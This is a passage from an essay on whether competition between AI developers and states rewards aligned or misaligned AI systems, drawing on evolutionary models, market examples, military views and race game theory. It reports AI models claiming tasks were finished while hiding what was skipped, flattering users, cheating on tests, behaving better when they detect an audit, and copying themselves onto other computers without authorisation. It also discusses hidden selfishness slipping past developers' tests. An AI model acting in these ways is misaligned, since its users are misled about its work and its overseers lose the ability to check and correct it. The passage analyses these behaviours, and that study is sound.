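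In a 2014 review of the theory, Hannes Rusch warned that fighters in these models may sacrifice less than they seem to. They may gain directly from victory, and the assumed pattern of conflict can make group members close relatives, so a fighter who dies for the group helps copies of his own genes survive. Choi and Bowles had already addressed both points. They found that a fighter's risk of death far outweighed any personal gain from victory. They also argued that kinship played no special part, because the groups in their model were fairly large and people moved between them and paired off at random. But the concern about kinship is harder to dismiss, because a group that victors have just repopulated consists largely of their relatives.

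Other models reach similar results with different assumptions. Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman's *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (2008) separates belligerence, which makes a group more likely to attack, from bravery, which makes an attack more likely to succeed. It finds that selection for both can be strong even in large groups, whereas in Choi and Bowles's simulation parochial altruists become rarer as groups grow. Lehmann's *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (2011) considers two ways a group might benefit from conquest. The victors can settle the losers' land, or take the losers' resources and grow for a while where they are. In a 2011 model by García and van den Bergh, favouritism towards insiders also evolves alongside hostility to outsiders, according to *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, a study of sectarian riots in Northern Ireland.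 The pairing of favouritism with hostility therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of rules for war, although all of these models assume that groups compete.

It is less clear whether real people combine the two traits, which Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) call "in-group love" and "out-group hate" in *Parochial Altruism*. Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune reviewed the experiments and thought the evidence for out-group hate was weak. According to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, the evidence that the two traits occur together is mixed in both small-scale and industrialised societies.

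Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural version in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured altruism by asking participants to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by asking them to divide money between an insider and an outsider when they could gain nothing themselves. In one study, 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could keep some money or pay it into a pool that helped fellow fans and harmed the other club's fans. More altruistic people paid in more, and so did more parochial people. Both traits still mattered when 425 American Democrats and Republicans played a version that also let them help their own side without hurting the other. However, the statistical model explained only 4% of the variation in harmful contributions, compared with 21% for harmless ones.

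The model also implies that conflict should make people both more altruistic and more parochial, but two studies each supported only half of this prediction. Böhm and colleagues compared 61 Nyangatom people in Ethiopia who lived near hostile neighbours with 50 who lived several days' walk away. In the border area, 54% had recently taken part in violent conflict, compared with 16% in the interior. The border group was more altruistic towards other Nyangatom but no more parochial. In a further study, 236 Americans were slightly more parochial in the rivalry they saw as most intense than in the one they saw as least intense, but no more altruistic. The same person's parochialism also varied from one outgroup to another, which the original model does not allow.

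### Choosing aggressive leaders

An army or company chooses its AI system deliberately, so the choice is more like electing a leader than like evolution over hundreds of generations. Lasse Laustsen, Michael Bang Petersen and others have studied whether people want more dominant leaders when their group is in conflict. They think our ancestors may have benefited from following a forceful person in a fight, who could hurt enemies and punish group members who shirked. Some Native American peoples, including the Navajo, had different leaders for war and peace.

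Most of the early experiments took place in North America and Western Europe. *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 5,008 people in 25 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to imagine a country at war, a country at peace with friendly neighbours, or just an election for a new leader. Participants then saw ten pairs of pictures and chose a leader from each pair. Each pair showed two versions of the same face, with its shape altered to look more dominant in one and less dominant in the other.

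Four kinds of test each broadly supported the idea. One looked at whether war made people choose more dominant faces, and another at whether conflict increased the appeal of dominance specifically, rather than prestige, which a leader earns through expertise and generosity. A third compared people who saw society as more or less dangerous, and the fourth compared countries with more or less reason to be alert to conflict.

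These are preferences about imagined wars, and the samples consisted mostly of students or other people who were easy to recruit. All four tests used the same data. Participants in the war group chose someone to lead the country "safely through the war", while those in the peace group chose someone to "make sure that everybody is alright". These are different jobs, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. Other experiments that Laustsen and colleagues mention found that people prefer prestigious leaders to dominant ones in every context, so conflict may make dominance more attractive but still less attractive than prestige.

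They also report only partial evidence that dominant leaders make their followers better off. If the same were true of AI, a frightened government might ask for a system with fewer limits whether or not that would help it win. Rivalry would then lead it to tolerate weak constraints even if competition did not reward the choice. This is a conjecture, because the participants were choosing people, not machines.

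### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary reasoning directly to AI. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

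Hendrycks then argues that this process will favour selfish systems. He imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, together with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company replaces that limit with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the stricter agent can, and can also break the law when that helps, so it should usually perform better. Competitors will have to copy this approach or fall behind. He also expects companies to stop checking their agents' work after months without errors, because checking costs money. Armies and governments face the same pressure from their rivals.

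This argument assumes that a limit never helps the company that imposes it. That is doubtful where customers will pay more for a law-abiding agent or where victims can sue.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" unusually broadly, to cover any behaviour that helps an AI system spread at people's expense, even if the system has no such intention. An AI that takes a worker's job counts, although it may be doing exactly what the employer wants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Under this definition, weakly constrained and misaligned systems can both be selfish. Hendrycks also expects AI systems to exaggerate their own usefulness or make themselves hard to switch off. But these traits work against the employer, so they can spread only if the employer fails to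 notice them or can no longer do without the system.

His main historical evidence is the change from programs like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to systems that learn for themselves. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, while the newer systems are far more capable but much harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up a safety property for performance, but not that they came to prefer systems that disobey them. They might also have made the same trade without competitors, because the gain in capability was so large.

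Hendrycks also considers whether selection between groups might make AI systems kinder. He concludes that it would produce "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness", and he thinks AI systems would come to treat one another as the in-group and people as outsiders. Choi and Bowles's model could instead be applied with each company or army and its AI systems as one group. Hendrycks's reasoning allows for this at first, because he says a mixed group can win as long as its human members add something. Once they add nothing, a group of only AI systems would do better. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long people will remain useful to the AI systems that work for them.

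### Breeding and running wild

The economics blog Marginal Revolution responded within weeks. Its post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that Hendrycks had reached a very pessimistic conclusion, a probability of doom above 80%, without a formal model. According to the post, such a model should include people copying and recommending the AI systems that please them, and should allow for people rewarding AI systems for good work, as employers reward staff. The post argues that few people look for ruthless assistants, though finance might be an exception.

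In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the first point further. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from having puppies. The result depends on who controls reproduction. At present, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

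They also deny that a competitive market must undo the breeder's work. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers have an unusually strong interest in a plane's safety, while someone who buys an AI agent to attack a competitor may be in no danger from it.

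Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about armies. If an army selects the AI systems that kill most effectively, people still control which systems reproduce, so the systems are still domesticated in the biologist's sense, as fighting dogs are. Their reply to Hendrycks therefore gives a reason to doubt that competition will make AI systems turn on their owners, but little reason to think that people the owners want to attack will be safe.

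They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human control, and competed for computing power and money, would be very dangerous. There is disagreement about how close this is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. Boudry welcomes the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than the paper suggests. Müller and colleagues answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but the abilities would make an ecosystem scenario possible.

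Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because breeders have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A developer could therefore select for obedience in every test and still end up with a system that disobeys in some unusual situation. Boudry and Friederich reply to a version of this worry in which an AI system hides its selfishness to survive selection. They say this version assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain, and that natural selection would be responsible only if the trait built up over many generations without developers catching it. Their reply defends their claim about evolution but gives little reassurance about deception, which they agree could arise in other ways.

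### From tribes to companies and armies

An AI system spreads when its developer runs more copies or trains a successor from it, or when a rival imitates it. A company can therefore acquire a rival's traits without being conquered. Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection has less effect when lineages borrow freely from each other. In the simulation, too, parochial altruists and war deaths become rarer as more people move between groups, because movement makes the groups more alike. But people in the simulation move at random, while companies copy whatever seems to work. If an aggressive marketing agent visibly raised one company's sales, that company's competitors could all have similar agents within weeks.

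Parochial altruism is puzzling because it involves personal sacrifice, which has no clear equivalent in AI. A fighter who dies has no more children, but a company can restore a copy of a military AI system after the enemy destroys the machine it ran on. The owner suffers most of the consequences of aggression instead, through legal penalties, lost customers and lost cooperation with rivals, including work on safety. Aggressive AI could therefore spread more easily than aggressive people did, because nothing inside the group would limit its spread unless the owner decided that these losses were too great.

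Defeat is also rarely as complete as in the simulation. When a company loses customers, the winner's system may take over their work, much as the victors' children fill empty places, but the loser usually survives and can try again with a new product. The second route in Lehmann's model, in which victors take resources and grow, fits this case better. The analogy is weak for states, because the simulation runs 20 groups through 50,000 generations, while only a handful of states compete to build the most advanced AI, and they may never fight a decisive war. With so few contests, selection can have little effect. A government that deploys a more aggressive system will more likely do so because it expects an advantage, and it may be wrong. A later section discusses economists' work on when appointing an aggressive agent does bring an advantage.

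The model gives the least support to the idea that competition favours disobedient AI. A parochial altruist is loyal to its own side and makes large sacrifices for it. The nearest equivalent to a misaligned system is a nonaltruist, who benefits from the group and contributes nothing. About 85% of people are nonaltruists in the peaceful state, but only about 15% are in the warlike state, because groups with too many of them lose wars. If the analogy held, rivalry would push companies and armies towards AI systems that are less misaligned but also less constrained, serving them more faithfully and treating outsiders worse.

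Two features of the simulation call for caution. First, the simulated fighters cannot pretend, so a group's strength in war is what it appears to be. An AI system might seem loyal until a crisis, and competition would remove it only after it had failed, if its owner survived the failure. Second, the simulation treats loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders as separate genes, so a simulated person can have any combination of the two. In real people they seem to be connected, though not in the way a military buyer would want. In four of the five studies by Böhm and colleagues, participants who were more generous to their own group also tended to be less parochial, with correlations between about 0.4 and 0.6. There was no correlation among the Nyangatom. AI systems may not resemble German students or American voters in this respect, but a developer who trains a system to disregard harm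 to outsiders would be wise to check whether it also disregards harm to its owner.

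## The view that competition rewards aligned systems

Some computer scientists, policy analysts and military experts expect competition to make AI systems better aligned, at least with the people who buy them. A misaligned system harms its own side first, so competitors have a selfish reason to avoid one. Customers may leave a product that lies to them or deletes their files, and officers have good reason not to use a weapon they cannot predict.

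### What a customer would pay for

Suppose a coding agent saves its user 10 hours on each task, but in 5% of tasks it hides a failure that later costs the user 100 hours. On average it saves 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours. If a competitor's agent hides failures in only 1% of tasks, it saves 9 hours, and a customer should be willing to pay up to four hours' wages more per task to use it. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is close to that of the *Market Incentives* model described earlier.)

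But if customers cannot tell the two agents apart, the developer of the more honest one can't charge more for it. And if the 100 hours fall on someone other than the user, both agents save the user 10 hours, so the extra honesty is worth nothing to the person paying.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason businesses keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded faster, had worse results, and fell behind Waymo after losing its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise and Uber did worse partly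 because they were less safe, though they leave open how Tesla's aggressive approach will turn out.

Four companies are a small sample, and regulators, not customers, took away Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that markets alone are enough. They say races to the bottom have been very common in the history of industry, and give examples from American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Companies in those industries could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and buyers and workers could not easily judge how safe the companies were. The races ended when regulation made the companies pay for accidents.

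Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of a market that still works badly. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, which people have blamed for many social problems. But it is hard to trace a harm to a particular feed, and researchers still disagree about the effects, so a social media company's reputation suffers less than a carmaker's does after a crash. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

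### Alignment as an engineering target

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that competition has already led the leading AI developers towards better alignment. He says the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for aligning them. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. In Petri, one AI system holds realistic conversations with a model and tries to draw it into deception, sabotage, flattery or helping with misuse, and a second system scores the model's behaviour. Developers can then change the model's training and run the audit again, much as they would work on its speed or accuracy.

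Audit scores improved a good deal during 2025. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time as Anthropic's. Simple changes had large effects. For example, extra training data and prompts almost eliminated one group of faults from the audits of newer Claude models. If alignment is this easy to improve, the alignment tax is small, and even a company in a hurry can bear it.

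But it's not clear that competition caused the improvement. Leike recalls growing nervous in early 2025, after several companies' models had cheated on tests or lied, and writing an internal memo about it. That sounds more like a researcher worried about safety than a company worried about sales, although it could have been both. A monopolist would not want its model to lie either. Rinehart also calls xAI "a different story altogether", even though it faced the same competitors, so competition was not enough to make every developer improve.

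The scores may overstate how well the models behave, since a model that detects an audit can behave better during it than in ordinary use. Anthropic found and removed training data that made one of its models more likely to detect tests. The finished model detected tests less often and also behaved better, so Leike's best guess is that awareness of testing accounts for only a small part of the progress. He adds that he cannot speak for other companies' models.

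Rinehart's optimism draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. This works as long as the mistakes are survivable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci also assume this when the firms in their model withdraw a faulty product. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also argues that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

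### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, because the updated model was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's rules for its models discourage this behaviour, so the behaviour was misaligned, even though the first users to try the update seemed to like it.

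Those users' approval was part of the problem, because one of several changes in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the part of its training that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both gone well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and chose to rely on the trial users' favourable response.

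The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users rewarded flattery in individual answers but objected when they saw more of it. They seem to have complained rather than left, since OpenAI does not mention losing any customers.

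OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar faults as reasons to block future launches, even if trial users liked the model. We would expect this response if competition rewards alignment. But the company still had reasons to please users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to passages in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. He said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

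The same investigation found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but the company overruled it. The April launch is still a doubtful example of tolerating misalignment, because the warnings were vague and OpenAI may not have known how bad the fault was. The October memo is more direct evidence that a safer model can be less popular, but it does not show that OpenAI made the model less safe to win users back.

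### Work that is hard to check

Users noticed the flattery within a weekend because they could see it on the screen, but other faults can stay hidden for much longer. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for long and difficult projects, they often skipped the harder parts of a task, said they had finished, and played down what was missing.

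In one case, Greenblatt asked the model to restructure a program so that its parts could run without waiting for one another. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and in its summary the model presented the old code as a feature that kept the program compatible with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked directly, the model said it had not done the restructuring.

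A second AI system can review the work, but Greenblatt found that a reviewer's rating was sometimes a poor guide to real progress. Runs in which the model cheated achieved less, although they looked better. This is a serious problem for the view that competition rewards alignment, because customers choose between products by how good the work looks. If improving the work's appearance is cheaper than improving the work itself, a competitive market may reward developers for improving the appearance instead.

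Greenblatt was pushing the models to their limits, and he expects people who use them for ordinary programming to see fewer of these faults. He also found that the models behaved much worse than Anthropic's published reports had led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measurements, and he suspects that commercial incentives to understate problems may have contributed.

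He does expect commercial incentives to fix much of the problem. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the faults he had described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar faults were very likely to persist in work that even experts struggle to judge.

Greenblatt also warns that trying to fix these faults could make some of them harder to find. A developer may train its models on customers' real projects, because the complaints come from those projects. If a customer notices a hidden mistake a month later and the developer penalises the model for it in training, the model may learn to make fewer mistakes or to hide them for longer.

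### Developers as their own customers

AI companies also have reason to care about these faults because they use their own models to build the next ones. According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the code for Anthropic's alignment research, running audits, and reading most of the records of how other models had behaved. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams there said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a model sabotaged its users' code, Anthropic would be among the first victims and would be better placed than most customers to detect the sabotage.

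This is probably the strongest commercial reason to want a loyal system, and it gets stronger as companies automate more of their research. But it doesn't apply equally to all research. Anyone can measure whether a model has made another model faster, but an argument that a future system will be safe is much harder to check. Greenblatt points out that a company could make its models honest and careful on the first kind of task without improving them much on the second. Leike reports that much of Anthropic's 2025 research on supervising advanced models focused on hard tasks without clear answers, and that it made little progress. He is more hopeful than Greenblatt that researchers can get around this problem, for instance by making more of alignment research measurable.

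Competition can correct a fault that hurts buyers if they notice it in time to switch to another seller. Buyers can easily notice when a model ignores instructions or deletes files. They are less likely to notice when it leaves work unfinished without telling them, and a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage would sell well until then. Competition gives sellers no reason to make a model less willing to harm others for its owner, since an owner may pay extra for an agent that will post fake complaints about a rival.

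### Weapons that work

Commanders have more to lose from an unreliable system than most customers do. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". An unsafe weapon is a bad weapon, and the people who use it may die if it fails. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, called it "ludicrous" to suggest putting any current language model in a fully lethal autonomous weapon. Marcus reprinted his comments in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

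Militaries can even be too cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz writes that leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. Survey research about a decade ago suggested that soldiers who needed air support preferred a plane with a pilot to a drone with the same capabilities.

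They can also trust a machine too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly forces because they overestimated the system's ability to tell friend from foe. An army can want a weapon to work and still misjudge whether it will. Horowitz is more worried about senior leaders, who may rely on AI advice without understanding its limits and who don't necessarily have the training or incentives of soldiers in the field.

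Rivalry matters most in his account when a nuclear-armed state doubts that it could strike back after being attacked. Such a state might automate its warning or launch systems even though it knows the automation is unreliable, because it fears that people would react too slowly. Under the same competitive pressure, a state confident that it could retaliate has less reason to take that risk.

A reliable weapon may also be better for bystanders. Horowitz contrasts modern guided weapons with the area bombing of the Second World War, in which planes dropped huge quantities of explosives to hit one target. But reliability does not determine which targets an army chooses. SecurityWeek reports that the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use" of the AI models it bought, and that Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed. An army can reject a system that disobeys orders and still object when a supplier limits the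 orders the army may give.

Authoritarian governments have a particular reason to want obedient AI. Horowitz argues that they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup, and could use AI to depend on fewer of them. A ruler who fears disloyal officers should also fear AI that disobeys, which is a reason to demand alignment. The same fear is also a reason to remove limits that might make an AI system refuse to fire on a crowd, as a conscientious officer might.

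### An enemy's safety

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to deploy unsafe civilian AI, because most of the accidents would happen at home. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and public fear of accidents held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. Their argument leaves out military AI, and it would not cover an accident that crossed borders.

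A state has a reason to care about its rival's precautions when an accident could cross borders. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so a safer Soviet arsenal was in America's interest. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes such decisions as a dilemma, because sharing safety technology makes an accident less likely but can also reveal secrets about a state's own weapons. Simple safety devices are easier to share because a rival may only need to hear about the idea, while complicated ones may require engineers from both sides to work together, which takes trust.

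Ding's later research casts doubt on the assumption that an authoritarian rival will neglect safety. He told Schmidt Sciences that China often leads the world on measures of safety in civil aviation and nuclear power. Even so, a shared interest in safety does not guarantee cooperation. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

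Horowitz would like to find an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons, that would make a rival's systems safer without making them more capable, but he says it is unclear how this could work. Unlike a lock on a warhead, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, urges researchers to develop safety techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages, because the least safe model limits how safe everyone is. Developers would have a reason to adopt such techniques without any agreement, but whoever discovered one first would also have a reason to keep it from rivals.

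## When accepting some misalignment is argued to be the lesser risk

If the least careful developer determines how much danger everyone faces, a careful developer may do harm by falling behind. Some people conclude that a company or state should sometimes deploy a system it doesn't fully trust, because a more reckless or hostile rival will build one anyway and slowing down would let that rival shape the future. The Pentagon has accepted a version of this argument, as a later section discusses.

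Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to give its owner complete military dominance. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 soldiers in that war, and Iraq lost at least 20,000. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up.

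Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement that would stop them. He still wants limits on developers, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he proposes compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block models that prove too dangerous.

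### A hostile rival and a careless one

Both men fear that a rival would misuse a system that works. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator whose robot police obey perfectly, so that no coup or uprising could remove him. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and so prefers societies that can discover and correct their mistakes. His worry is not just that American values are better. On this view, the danger is that the wrong people would control an aligned system, and better safety work by the rival would not reduce it.

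The rival might also build a system that nobody controls. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an American model, develop it with less caution and reach superintelligence first. If nobody controls the system, the rival's values hardly matter, because the system would not follow them. Someone who fears only carelessness should therefore be glad to share safety research with the rival, while someone who fears misuse may want to keep it secret.

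*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes the fear of misuse, arguing that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, while the relevant question is whether it is aggressive towards other countries. Aschenbrenner cites China's threats against Taiwan, but these are weak evidence that China would use superintelligence to conquer the world.

It is also unclear how much the winner's own citizens would benefit from victory. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also let the few people who control it overpower their own country. They think the system would need principles that override its operators' orders, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal ones. Amodei has a similar worry about automated drone armies. An American project that skipped such limits to save time could therefore endanger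 the democracy it was meant to protect.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain a lead of perhaps two years so that it can use part of that lead to make its systems safer, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He predicts a "no holds barred" race if the lead is only two months. Some of his proposals, such as protecting AI companies from spies, would lengthen the lead without making any system less safe. Where gaining a lead does make systems less safe, the plan works only if the government eventually uses the lead to make them safer, and a government that fears its rival can always find a reason to wait.

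### When haste pays

On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues used, a state's own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose the state wins with probability p, its own system is safe with probability s, and the rival's is safe with probability r. Its expected payoff is

ps + (1 − p)r(1 − e).

Haste raises p and lowers s. Losing is worth r(1 − e) to the state, so haste is better if the product p × s rises by more than the increase in p multiplied by r(1 − e).

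For example, suppose a state wins 40% of the time with a safety level of 0.95 if it is careful, and 70% of the time with a safety level of 0.8 if it is hasty. Haste raises its chance of winning by 0.3 and its chance of a safe win by 0.18, from 0.38 to 0.56. Haste is therefore better only if r(1 − e) is below 0.18/0.3, or 0.6. The table shows the result for different rivals.

| Rival's safety | Enmity | r(1 − e) | Does haste pay? | Disaster risk with care | Disaster risk with haste |
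|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Yes | 20% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | No | 20% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | 32% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 | Yes | 5% | 15.5% |

When the rival's safety level is 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, the state does better by rushing because it would rather win, even though rushing raises the total risk of disaster from 20% to 23%.

If enmity is zero, the state cares only about avoiding a disaster, so haste helps exactly when it makes a disaster less likely. This is the argument from carelessness alone, and its condition is hard to meet. The rival's safety level must be below 0.6, even though the state's own level when it hurries is 0.8. It isn't enough for the rival to be slightly more reckless, because hurrying also makes the state's system less safe in the 40% of cases where it would have won without hurrying.

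In the last row, the rival is as careful as the state could be, so the rival's carelessness is no reason to hurry. Hurrying is still worthwhile for the state because it dislikes losing, but hurrying triples the risk. Other countries would share this risk and gain little from the state winning instead of its rival. A government that cites its rival's poor safety to justify hurrying should therefore be able to show that hurrying reduces the total risk, which is much harder than showing that the rival is dangerous.

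### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

These calculations hold the rival's behaviour fixed, but a rival can respond to haste by hurrying too. Suppose instead that two states are equally capable. Each wins half the time if both are careful or both hurry, and a state that hurries alone wins 70% of the time. Safety levels are again 0.95 with care and 0.8 with haste. If enmity is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the first state's payoff first.

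| | Second state is careful | Second state hurries |
|---|---|---|
| First state is careful | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.29, 0.56 |
| First state hurries | 0.56, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 0.40, although each would get 0.48 if neither hurried.

If enmity falls to 0.4, the payoffs change.

| | Second state is careful | Second state hurries |
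|---|---|---|
| First state is careful | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.73 |
| First state hurries | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.64, 0.64 |

Now each state does best by matching the other, which makes this a coordination game (some writers call it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt). A state should be careful if it is at least 40% sure that the other will be. At an enmity of 0.5, it would need to be 78% sure. Above about 0.55, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does best by not being careful even if it is certain that the other will be. Below an enmity of about 0.28, each state should be careful whatever the other does.

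Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model states that either race to superintelligence or pause, and find the same three possibilities plus a fourth, in which the leader pauses while the weaker state races. The leader fears a disaster and expects to stay ahead anyway, but its pause gives the weaker state a chance to overtake it. So a large lead makes it easier for the leader to be careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but doesn't necessarily make its rival careful.

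One analysis of an AI race between two states assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster and that pausing carries none. The 15% is a chosen value, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Pausing becomes attractive to both states once they think a disaster would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning the race.

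### An agreement not to build

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, applies this reasoning to an agreement under which nobody would build superintelligence. It responds to Hunter Ash, who argued earlier that year that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked, but that if its rival secretly builds a working superintelligence, the race is already over. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

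In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds, and each side's payoff is 0. Winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and a disaster costs both sides D. If p is the probability that the winner loses control, a side that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative when

p > W/(W + D).

Above that probability of disaster, the race is a coordination game, because neither side wants to build if the other holds back. The threshold is 50%, as Ash says, only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%, so by their own estimates an agreement could be in both sides' interest.

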